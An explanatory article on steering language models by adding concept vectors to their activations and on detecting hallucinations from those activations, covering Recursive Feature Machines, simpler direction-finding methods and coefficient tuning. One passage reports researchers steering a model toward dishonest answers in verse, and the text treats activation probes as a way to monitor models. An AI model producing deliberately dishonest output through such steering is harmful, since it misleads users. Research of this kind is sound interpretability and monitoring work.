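# Steering internal concepts to improve narrow tasks and detect hallucinations in language models

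## What concept steering and hallucination detection are

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next fragment, picking one and appending it. In computing these probabilities, the network produces many intermediate numbers called activations. Concept steering changes the activations during generation to alter the output, for example to make it more poetic or switch it to C++, without retraining the model or giving it new instructions. Activation-based hallucination detection examines the activations, without changing them, for signs that an answer is made up.

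Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin combined the two lines of work in "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", published in *Science* on 19 February 2026. UC San Diego's announcement, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, reports that steering improved performance on narrow tasks such as translating Python code to C++, and that the same method identified hallucinations. The researchers conclude that "the models know more than they express in responses". The first version of the paper, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and its code experiment translated Python to JavaScript.

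### From tokens to activations

The models in these studies are mostly decoder-only transformers, the design used in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, which anyone can download. A tokenizer first splits the prompt X into T tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding layer E turns each token into a vector of k numbers, producing a table A₁ = E(X) with T rows and k columns. Each block in a stack then computes a new table of the same shape from the previous one, so A₂ = B₂(A₁), A₃ = B₃(A₂) and so on. Within a block, an attention step updates each row using the rows of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step updates each row separately. A readout layer converts the final table into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software samples the next token from those probabilities.

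An activation is one row of one of these tables, the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model used in several of the studies, has 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives about 3,200 activations, each with several thousand entries. Each block adds to the vectors it receives rather than overwriting them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes an activation as the sum of the token's embedding and everything the attention and feed-forward steps have contributed so far. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 14 therefore carries through to the later layers. Detection studies often read only the last token's activation, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last row can draw on the whole text.

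### Concepts as directions

A list of k numbers is also a point in a k-dimensional space. The working assumption behind steering is that moving the point in a certain direction, called a concept vector, strengthens a certain concept, and moving it in the opposite direction weakens that concept.

The idea predates today's models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman" in the word vectors of an early language model, so adding a single male-to-female vector to "king" gives a result near "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that such findings depend heavily on the test. For example, one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

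The name "linear representation hypothesis" became popular after a 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues argued that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version, that all features are represented this way, is almost certainly false. For example, transformers represent the days of the week in a circle. Plenty of evidence supports the weaker version, that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues list sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and hallucination among the features for which researchers have found linear structure in particular models.

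They object that the weak reading is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Success with one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models, and the result can even depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained probes on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours" instead. So the claim that hallucination is a direction applies to a given model, layer and set of examples, and needs to be checked for each. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) is less strict, treating steering as useful even if linearity holds only approximately or locally.

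Another difficulty is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which three independent concepts share a plane. They cannot all be at right angles to one another, so steering one also changes at least one other. Overlap also affects how well a direction can be estimated. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction estimated from a finite set of examples may pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept. If the made-up answers in a training set are longer than the true ones, the "hallucination" direction will partly represent length.

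### Reading a direction and writing to it

To read a concept without changing the model's output, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained on labeled activations. A linear probe is a direction w. Its score for an activation h is w·h, the sum of the products of matching entries, and a high score suggests that the concept is present.

Steering means writing a concept into the model's activations during generation. The software replaces the activation vector h with h + εc, where c is the concept vector and ε, the steering coefficient, sets how much of c is added. Beaglehole and colleagues, who call ε the control coefficient, make this replacement for every token and can do so at every layer.

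Three measures are common for grading probes and other detectors. Accuracy is the share of cases that the detector classifies correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are real and the share of real cases that the detector flags, and it is useful when one class is much rarer than the other. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. A detector can score much better on one measure than on another. When Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to find hallucinations in one collection of texts, its accuracy was 54.3% but its F1 was zero because it caught none.

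The best direction for reading a concept from a model's activations need not be the best for writing it into them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows why with two concepts. If the vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a probe that responds to "cat" and ignores "happy" must be at right angles to the "happy" vector, which tilts it away from the "cat" vector. Adding the probe direction to an activation would then push it in a somewhat different direction from the "cat" vector.

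Sadeghi and Becker compared how well the same directions detect and steer a concept in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The directions ranged from the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, to a direction that corrects for how widely the examples spread within each class, which makes for a cleaner classifier. They compared steering at an equal side effect on unrelated text, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means. When steering towards truthful answers, however, a direction close to the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference in means. The best probe steered sentiment about as well as the difference in means, though Sadeghi and Becker attribute this largely to using different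 texts for probing and steering.

Discussing their own results, Beaglehole and colleagues note that English is trivial to tell from Chinese because the two scripts share almost no characters, and that nothing guarantees a direction separating the languages will also make a model translate. It often does, which they consider perhaps the most surprising thing about these representations. Good steering on code is therefore weak evidence of good hallucination detection, and vice versa. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) score steering and concept detection as separate tasks in *AXBENCH* for this sort of reason.

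### Three cases under one word

A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Researchers disagree about which of these failures should count. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, calls a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the text in the prompt and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data. Under that definition, an answer that was right when training ended but is now out of date is a factual error, not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. A detection score therefore means little unless readers know the rule used to label the examples.

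For the question of hidden knowledge, the more important distinction is what the model had available when the false statement appeared.

In the simplest case of hallucination, the model has no usable association between the question and the right answer but produces something plausible anyway. Even an ideal detector could only reveal that the model lacks the fact. The model would then have to abstain or get the answer from an outside source.

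A model can also answer wrongly even when it has the fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked each question six times, kept the ones a model got right every time, and asked those again under altered prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be entirely factual and precise. Across three models and two question sets, the models got 4–24% of these questions wrong under the altered prompts. The highest rates came from prompts that already contained false answers. Distinguishing these errors from ignorance matters in practice, because a one-line request for accuracy corrected 9–51% of them, but at most about 3% of errors where the model had never produced the right answer.

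The border between the two cases is blurry. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) adds a category between them, in which the right answer is one of several candidates and the model has no clear preference. Sampling can also wrongly suggest that a model cannot answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker calculate that if a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, five samples will all miss it with probability 0.77. They therefore ask whether a correct answer is "reachable" and make no claim about whether the model knows it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that 79.2% of the researchers it surveyed rated missing versus misapplied knowledge as the most critical dimension of hallucination. Yet most of the papers it reviewed that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had never tried rewording the prompt first.

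In the remaining case, the model reads false text that someone else wrote. A benchmark shows it a passage, possibly the output of another model, and the detector uses the reading model's activations to judge whether the passage contains a hallucination. A good score shows that these activations carry some information about the passage, but not whether they would also reflect the model's own mistakes. Most of the hallucination tests in *Aggregate and conquer* are of this kind. One of the tests involves no false text and instead sorts users' questions by how they are likely to provoke a hallucinated reply.

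### What the claim would have to show

In the *Science* paper, the team searched for 512 concepts, from a fear of buttons to the persona of Ada Lovelace, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. They used an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine, which learns from labelled prompts which directions matter for a concept. UC San Diego reports that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples. The team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude because outsiders cannot access their activations.

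The claim that language models "know more than they express" can mean several things. The 2025 version opens with an example from Nicholas Carlini, in which GPT-3.5 first replied that it did not have the exact number of BBC staff, then gave the figure when asked indirectly. In that case, a better prompt was enough to get the answer. Radhakrishnan makes a stronger claim to MIT News, that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". Supporting this claim requires showing that steering works better than a good prompt.

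An unsteered model is a poor baseline for code translation if its prompt doesn't ask for a translation. In the 2025 experiment, the prompt asked the model to restate a Python program, and only the concept vector directed it to switch languages. Success there shows that a vector can stand in for an instruction, but not that it works better than one. A fair comparison would give the same model an explicit request to translate, worded with as much care as the researchers took in choosing the steering coefficient. A judge model, which is a language model prompted to rate the output, can give high marks to a program that doesn't compile, so researchers need to run the translated code against test cases to establish whether it works.

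To be useful for detecting hallucinations, activations would have to predict errors better than simpler signals do, such as the model's own judgment of its answer when asked or the spread of its output probabilities. Sadeghi and Becker compared their probe with the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. With some exceptions, the probe was better at identifying questions for which a correct answer was reachable, but it did not separate hesitant errors from confident ones any better than entropy did in any of the three models.

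A probe's score may also reflect the surface of the text. A probe could tell English from Chinese perfectly by the script alone, without revealing anything hidden, and false passages may likewise differ from true ones in length, style or vocabulary. A classifier trained only on the words, without the activations, would show how much of the score comes from such cues. Even a probe that outperforms this and the other baselines has learned from labels that people supplied, and may be tracking something that merely correlates with error. The phrase "know more than they express" applies most literally when the model has the right fact but gives a wrong answer, so evidence from that case should count the most.

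## How a concept direction is found in a model's activations

To find a concept vector, researchers collect prompts that contain the concept and prompts that don't, run them all through the model, record the activations, and look for a direction along which the two groups of activations differ. Methods differ mainly in how they compute this direction.

### From labelled prompts to one vector per layer

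Beaglehole and colleagues wanted a vector that would make Llama-3.1-8B take the surname "Newton" to mean Isaac Newton, the physicist, rather than Cam Newton, the American football player. They took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and placed each under the question "Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?" They labeled sentences about the physicist 1 and sentences about the football player 0. The prompts did not have to come in matched pairs, and for some concepts real text worked better than synthetic examples.

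For steering from Python to JavaScript, each prompt contained an instruction to complete a translation, a Python program from a collection of LeetCode exercises, and the first half of a second version of the program. That half was in JavaScript in prompts labeled 1 and in Python in prompts labeled 0. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design for C++, with 200 prompts, half requesting a C++ solution to an exercise and half a Python solution. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the examples from a short description of the concept instead of collecting text.

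The choice of prompts decides what the vector means, as the one that Beaglehole and colleagues used to induce hallucinations shows. Each training prompt contained a fact, a question about it and the beginning of an answer. Where that answer was false, the prompt also included the instruction "Make up an answer to the question that seems correct." Where it was true, the instruction was to complete the answer with the correct information. The instruction alone is enough to tell the two groups apart, so the vector may represent being told to invent something rather than being wrong. (For detecting hallucinations, they used the labels supplied with the benchmarks instead.)

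The vectors for the 512 concepts in the *Science* paper also come from prompts with instructions. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reuses and describes that data. Each prompt asks for the model's thoughts on one of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it." Half of the prompts also begin with a prefix that activates the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." The resulting vector summarizes how the prefix changes the activations, so each concept is one that someone could already put into a prompt.

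The software runs each prompt through the model and keeps the last token's activation at every layer. The model doesn't need to generate any text. With n prompts and 32 layers, this gives 32 datasets, each with n activations h₁, …, hₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ. For each layer, the software fits a predictor of the label, extracts a direction from it and rescales that direction to length 1, so that the steering coefficient alone sets the size of the change to the activations. Beaglehole and colleagues leave out the predictor's usual constant term because they found that including it made the directions worse for steering.

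The last step is to choose the sign of the concept vector c. Some methods find a line in activation space but don't determine which direction along it corresponds to more of the concept. The software computes the position of each training activation along c, c·hᵢ, and correlates these positions with the labels. If the correlation is negative, it replaces c with −c. The sign matters only for steering, because a detector can learn to use a reversed vector.

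### Difference in means, PCA and regression

To see how the simpler methods work, suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two prompts with the concept have activations (2, 5) and (2, −5), and two without it have (0, 5) and (0, −5). The first number depends on whether the concept is present. The second varies much more, but for an unrelated reason, such as the prompt's topic.

The difference in means subtracts one group's average from the other's:

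c ∝ (average of hᵢ where yᵢ = 1) − (average of hᵢ where yᵢ = 0)

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". The averages here are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so their difference is (2, 0) and the unit vector is (1, 0), which is the right answer. The method works here because the 5 and the −5 cancel within each group. If both positive examples had been at (2, 5), the difference would have been (2, 5), which points mostly along the irrelevant axis.

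Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors is most spread out. To use it here, the software pairs each positive example with a negative one and takes the differences:

dᵢ = bᵢ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), c = top eigenvector of d₁d₁ᵀ + … + dₙdₙᵀ

Here bᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and dᵢdᵢᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of dᵢ. The top eigenvector of the summed table is the unit vector c that maximizes the sum of the (c·dᵢ)². The random signs don't change this table, but they matter when PCA software first subtracts the average difference. Without them, that subtraction would remove the shift the method is meant to find.

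With well-matched pairs, both differences in the example are (2, 0), and PCA picks the first axis. If (2, 5) is instead badly matched with (0, −5), and (2, −5) with (0, 5), the differences are (2, 10) and (2, −10). Their squared entries add up to 8 along the first axis and 200 along the second, so PCA picks the irrelevant second axis. The sign rule can't correct this, because positions along that axis have zero correlation with the labels.

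Linear regression uses the labels directly. It looks for the weights w that minimize

(y₁ − w·h₁)² + … + (yₙ − w·hₙ)² + λ‖w‖²

where the last term is a penalty on large weights. The concept vector is w divided by its length. Without the penalty, the four points give w = (1/2, 0), or the predictor f(x) = x₁/2, which outputs exactly 1 for both positives and 0 for both negatives.

Logistic regression also learns one weight per entry, but it converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most likely, usually with a similar penalty. Neither kind of regression needs pairs, and both find the first axis in this example despite the large second coordinate, because that coordinate doesn't help predict the label.

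### Recursive Feature Machines

Both regressions assume that the score changes at a constant rate along a single direction. A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) instead fits a nonlinear predictor, measures which directions affect the predictor's output, and fits it again with more weight on those directions.

The predictor is a kernel machine, which scores a new activation by its similarity to the training activations. Beaglehole and colleagues measure similarity with the Laplace kernel:

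K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / s)

In this formula, x and z are two activations, s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. M starts as the identity matrix, so the square root is at first the ordinary distance between x and z. Identical activations have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity close to 0.

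The algorithm then repeats two steps. The first is kernel ridge regression:

f(x) = α₁K(x, h₁) + … + αₙK(x, hₙ), where α = (K + μI)⁻¹y

Each training activation contributes to the score in proportion to its similarity to x. In the formula for the weights α, K is the n × n table of similarities between training activations, y is the list of labels, I is the identity matrix, and μ is a positive number that keeps the predictor from fitting every label exactly.

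The second step computes the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

M = (1/n) [∇f(h₁)∇f(h₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(hₙ)∇f(hₙ)ᵀ]

The gradient ∇f(hᵢ) is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the prediction changes with one entry of the activation. Multiplying every pair of slopes gives a k × k table, and the AGOP is the average of these tables over all training prompts. The AGOP then replaces M in the kernel, and the procedure repeats from the first step.

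In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first fit is f(x) = x₁/2, the same as in linear regression. (A real Laplace kernel would give a more complicated function, but this one keeps the arithmetic short.) The gradient is (1/2, 0) at all four points, so the AGOP has 1/4 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Using this matrix as the new M shrinks the distance between the two positive examples, (2, 5) and (2, −5), from 10 to 0, but shrinks the distance between (2, 5) and the negative example (0, 5) only from 2 to 1. The next fit therefore treats the two positives as the same point and depends only on the first coordinate, which separates positives from negatives.

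After the last round, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the unit vector c that maximizes the average of (c·∇f(hᵢ))² over the training data. A small step in this direction changes the prediction most on average. In the example, this is the first axis. Beaglehole and colleagues compare the procedure to a "supervised PCA". Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which the activations vary most, so it could pick out the large second coordinate in the example. The AGOP is computed from how the prediction varies, and the prediction has zero slope along that coordinate.

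RFM can also find directions that the averages miss. If the second positive example moves from (2, −5) to (−2, −5), the concept is present when the first coordinate is far from zero in either direction. Both groups then average (0, 0), and the difference in means and both regressions find no direction. The curved predictor f(x) = x₁²/4 still fits all the labels, and its AGOP still has the first axis as its top eigenvector. But finding this axis isn't enough to steer along it, because the first coordinate has zero correlation with the labels and neither direction consistently gives more of the concept. A fixed push towards positive values would move (−2, −5) closer to the negative examples. RFM's flexibility is therefore a clearer advantage for detection than for steering with a single vector.

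An RFM can also learn from labels other than 0 and 1. Beaglehole and colleagues trained one to predict the star ratings of Amazon appliance reviews from activations. The resulting sentiment vector moved the ratings in generated reviews gradually between the extremes. Linear regression can use such labels too, but PCA and the difference in means need two groups.

Finding a concept direction takes little computing power, because the language model itself needs no training and the system of equations is only as large as the number of prompts. In the 2025 experiments, RFM ran for eight rounds on each layer, with the settings s and μ chosen on held-out examples. Some concepts needed only 64 labelled prompts. UC San Diego reports that the computation took less than a minute. The graphics processor used was an Nvidia A100, a data-centre model released in 2020.

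### How much the method matters

Some of the early evidence for RFM comes from individual answers. Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B what Newton was known for while steering it towards the footballer of that name. Steering with the RFM vector produced an account of his career as a quarterback. The PCA vector produced a description of a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers, and the linear-regression vector produced a claim that he invented baseball. These examples suggest that the other two vectors captured a vaguer concept, like "American sportsman", but a few selected answers can't establish which method is better in general.

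Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan ran a much larger comparison, using the 512 concepts from the *Science* paper, which Radhakrishnan co-led. The concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts and "topophiles" (people who love a particular place). For each concept, they asked the steered model five questions and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer expressed the concept. They tried several steering coefficients and kept the best result for each question, so a user who has to choose one coefficient in advance should expect lower scores.

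The comparison showed that the choice of which token to read can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Llama's chat format ends every prompt with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the reply, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* paper used the closing marker for these concepts. With RFM and everything else held fixed, Davarmanesh and colleagues got an average score of 61.3% from the opening marker, 26.6% from "assistant", 49.3% from the closing marker and 39.9% from the line break. The best token varied with the type of concept. Switching from the opening to the closing marker lowered the score for fears from 74.5% to 10.3% but raised the score for moods from 72.5% to 99.0%.

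Testing every way to choose one of four tokens at each of 32 layers would take 4³² runs, so Davarmanesh and colleagues use attention to choose the tokens instead. A transformer's attention step gives each token a set of weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. For each layer, they add up each candidate token's attention to the words of the prefix and pick the token with the highest total on any of the prompts. They reason that a token that attends strongly to "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" probably carries much of that concept.

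They also replaced the labels. Originally, every prompt with the prefix had the label 1, even though a prefix about being afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" far more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" Their "soft" label for each prompt with the prefix is the chosen token's total attention to the prefix in that prompt. Prompts without the prefix keep the label 0.

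| Method | Closing marker at every layer | Attention-guided token | Attention-guided token and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.1% | 74.4% | not applicable |
| PCA | 40.9% | 73.8% | not applicable |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% | not reported |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

*Average steering scores for Llama-3.1-8B across the 512 concepts, from Davarmanesh and colleagues.*

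RFM scores highest in every column, but it leads the difference in means by only 7 points in the first column and 4 in the second. Choosing better tokens added 29 points for RFM and 32 for the difference in means. Linear regression with soft labels outperforms RFM with ordinary labels. Much of the apparent limit on which concepts a model can be steered towards came from where the researchers read the activations and how they labelled them.

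PCA scored almost the same as the difference in means, even though its pairs were random and the two groups contained different statements, which could have caused the bad matching from the two-dimensional example. The prefix probably shifted the activations far more than the differences between statements did, which would make these concepts a fairly easy case for simple methods.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the soft-label runs had ten steering coefficients to choose from, and the ordinary-label runs had six. RFM with ordinary labels stayed at about 78% when it had the same ten, so the extra coefficients don't explain the improvement. Soft labels helped less consistently in larger models. They raised the score from 74.7% to 83.0% in Llama-3.3-70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. With three times as many prompts, soft labels were slightly ahead in Llama-3.1-70B too, at 84.3% against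 83.4%.

Attention can also help to choose which layers to steer. For each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues shuffled the chosen token's attention weights 500 times to see how often chance alone would put as much attention on the prefix. They then ranked the layers by how often the real attention was significantly above chance. On a sample of 25 concepts, steering the highest-ranked layers worked much better than steering the lowest-ranked ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 5 to 20 generally ranked highest, but steering every layer still gave the best results. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 layers worked best, and steering half of them worked almost as well. The ranking is therefore more useful for locating a concept, or for steering fewer layers with little loss in performance, than for raising the best achievable score.

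All of this depends on having a prefix that activates the concept. The Newton sentences have no such prefix, and neither do passages that a benchmark labels as true or false. The increase from 49.3% to 94.8% is therefore little evidence of how well anyone can extract a direction for factual error.

### Finding features without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find directions without anyone first naming a concept and labeling examples of it, which every method so far requires. It is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what a direction represents by looking at the texts in which it is active. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge this way, and strengthening it made their Claude model bring its answers back to the bridge.

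An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but Beaglehole and colleagues note that it is hard to isolate a particular one, such as hallucination, among all the features it finds. A supervised method avoids this search by using labelled examples. But given two groups of prompts, it will nearly always return some direction, whether or not the model represents the intended concept. The direction therefore has to be tested on new examples to see whether it captures that concept.

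### Separating two classes and turning one into the other

A direction that passes such a test as a detector may still fail at steering. Regression and RFM find directions that separate two groups, whereas steering has to turn a member of one group into the corresponding member of the other. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of two elongated clouds of points, and it is easy to reproduce numerically.

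Suppose that three English sentences have activations (−3, −3), (0, 0) and (3, 3), and that their Chinese translations have activations (−1, −3), (2, 0) and (5, 3). Adding (2, 0) turns each English activation into that of its translation, so (2, 0) is the ideal steering vector. But it is a poor detector, because the first coordinates of the English sentences (−3, 0 and 3) overlap with those of the Chinese ones (−1, 2 and 5), and no cut-off separates the two languages. The ideal detector points along (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ is 0 for every English sentence and 2 for every Chinese one.

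Steering with the detector's direction adds (1, −1) to the English sentence at (0, 0), which moves it to (1, −1). The detector classifies this point as Chinese because x₁ − x₂ = 2, but the correct translation was at (2, 0). In a real model, the result might be fluent Chinese that means something else.

In this example, the difference in means is (2, 0), the ideal steering vector. Linear regression gives the predictor (x₁ − x₂)/2, whose AGOP has the detector's direction as its top eigenvector, so RFM could in principle have the same problem. However, the example favours the difference in means because it assumes that one shift converts every sentence, which may not hold for real languages.

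No single method did best across the experiments. In Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness, as in the example, the difference in means detected the concept less well than the best probes but steered it better. Across the 512 concepts, linear regression was the weakest steering method with the improved tokens, which would also fit this pattern. But RFM, which also learns to separate the examples, was the strongest. Beaglehole and colleagues regard the link between detecting and steering as a fundamental open question.

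Hsu and colleagues tested whether directions that steer a model well also detect concepts. They used LoRA and ReFT, two methods that fine-tune a model by training a small addition to it on example answers, and limited each addition to a single direction per layer. These directions steered effectively but detected the same kinds of concept only slightly better than random directions did. On several tasks, even a random direction could steer the model if the amount added was learned for each context, although it usually did worse than a vector extracted from a probe. Changing the model's output is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents the concept. The RFM vectors in the same study both steered the model well and detected the concepts with high accuracy.

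## How a direction is added during generation, and what it disturbs

Most of the difficulty in steering with concept vectors is in choosing the steering coefficient, whichever method produced the vectors. A coefficient that is too small hardly changes the output, and one that is too large makes the model start to write nonsense.

### The steering equation

With the layer ℓ and the token t written out, the replacement of h with h + εc becomes

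h(ℓ, t) → h(ℓ, t) + ε c(ℓ)

at every chosen layer and token. The vector differs between layers, but the steering coefficient ε is usually the same for all of them. Hsu and colleagues put this down to cost, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. Five candidate values at each of 32 layers would give 5³² settings to test.

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the software steers every layer. It adds εc(1) to all 100 activations at layer 1. Layer 2 computes its output from the altered activations, the software adds εc(2) to that output, and so on up to the last layer. The software then samples the next token and makes the same additions when the model processes that token. Setting ε to 0 restores the original model.

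Because c(ℓ) has length 1, the addition raises the activation's score along it by exactly ε:

c·(h + εc) = c·h + ε

This holds only at the point of the addition. The later layers are nonlinear and can amplify the change, cancel part of it or turn it into something else. Doubling ε therefore doubles the size of the added vector but doesn't necessarily double how much of the concept appears in the text.

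Beaglehole and colleagues steered towards two concepts at once by adding a weighted sum of their vectors. To get dishonest answers in verse, they gave poetry a weight of 1.2 and dishonesty a weight of 1.0, then multiplied the sum by a coefficient of 0.4, so each layer received 0.48 times its poetry vector and 0.40 times its dishonesty vector.

### Choosing layers, tokens and sign

Beaglehole and colleagues steered every layer for code translation. For the two Newtons, they also tried leaving out the last five layers and kept whichever setting worked better. Other researchers steer a single layer. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried each model's layers in turn and chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7B and layer 17 for Gemma-7B. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) searched only between 25% and 80% of the way through the model, because earlier work had found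 the middle layers the most responsive.

The software can steer every token, only the tokens the model generates, or only those after the user's instruction. Steering the prompt changes how the model processes the question, not just how it answers. To avoid affecting unrelated requests, Siu and colleagues also include a conditional method, which steers only if the activations are similar enough to a second vector that marks the relevant kind of prompt.

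Many searches also include negative coefficients, which push away from the concept.

### Tuning the strength

Researchers usually set the coefficient with a grid search, generating answers with each of several candidate values and keeping the value whose answers score best. They should do this on prompts that are not in the final test, because a value chosen for its score on the test prompts will look better than it is. Hsu and colleagues chose their fixed coefficients on ten examples per task and tested them on 50 other prompts. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) selected one strength per method on the same prompts they used for scoring, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

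Researchers also disagree about how to choose the best steering strength. Ding and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most control over the target behaviour on held-out questions, without penalising damage elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses the highest strength that keeps a model's incoherence score at or below 10%. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adjusts each method's coefficient until the output reaches a set coherence score, so that no method can score higher by steering more strongly at the expense of coherence. Siu and colleagues discard a setting if it shifts the model's next-token probabilities too far on ordinary requests. The same vector could get a different coefficient under each rule, so a steering method's score is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

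The quality of the vector limits how strongly it can be applied. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), ten examples are enough to capture a direction, but vectors built from 100 or more are less noisy and can be used with larger coefficients before the text becomes incoherent. The distance between the two groups of activations did not predict how well steering worked.

All this makes tuning much slower than finding the vector. Hsu and colleagues needed an average of 3,910 seconds per task, or about 65 minutes, to search for one coefficient for Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all of that time was spent generating and grading text. UC San Diego reports that finding and steering a concept takes "less than a minute", which is probably too short to include such a search.

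### Why a coefficient does not carry over to another model

For translation from Python to JavaScript, Beaglehole and colleagues searched coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4 to 9 for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma needed coefficients about ten times as large even though both models received vectors of length 1 at every layer.

The likely reason is that activations differ in length between models. For example, an invented activation h = (6, 8) has length 10, and the concept vector c = (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to it. Steering with a coefficient of ε = 0.6 moves the activation to (6.48, 7.64), which turns it by about 3.4° and barely changes its length. The turn matters more than the length because each layer rescales its input before using it. In a model where the same activation was (60, 80), a coefficient of 0.6 would turn it by only about a third of a degree, and a 3.4° turn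 would take a coefficient of 6.

A single addition turns the activation by only 3.4°, but the software repeats the addition at every layer, and each layer passes its input on, so the changes can build up enough to switch a program into another language. If all 32 concept vectors pointed the same way and the layers did nothing else, the additions would sum to 32 × 0.6 = 19.2. The activation would end up at (21.36, −3.52), a turn of about 62°. If the 32 vectors were all at right angles to one another, which takes more than two dimensions, the total would be only 0.6 × √32, or about 3.4, and the turn about 19°. In a real model, the layers also react to each change and add contributions of their own, so neither figure is a prediction, but both show why a coefficient that works when applied at every layer may be far too weak when applied at only one.

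The best coefficient also depends on how a method scales its vectors. Ding and colleagues, who steer one layer, found that in Llama-2-7B a coefficient of 1 worked best for difference-in-means vectors and 20 for PCA vectors. Much of the gap is probably due to length, since a principal component normally has length 1 and a raw difference between averages keeps its own length. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reduces this confusion by stating strength as a fraction of the typical activation size at the steered layer. A strength of 0.4 then means roughly the same relative size in any model, though it doesn't guarantee the same effect.

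### Letting the input set the strength

A fixed coefficient pushes equally hard on every prompt and every token, whether or not the text already expresses the concept. In Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), which Hsu and colleagues introduced in April 2026, the concept vector stays fixed but the coefficient depends on the activation:

ε(ℓ, t) = u(ℓ)·h(ℓ, t) + a(ℓ)

Here u(ℓ) is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of the activation, and a(ℓ) is a learned constant. Hsu and colleagues call the two together a "sensing vector". With u = (0.1, 0) and a = −0.3, the activation (6, 8) gets a coefficient of 0.3, which moves it towards the concept, and (−6, 8) gets −0.9, which moves it away. If u is zero, the coefficient is fixed for each layer.

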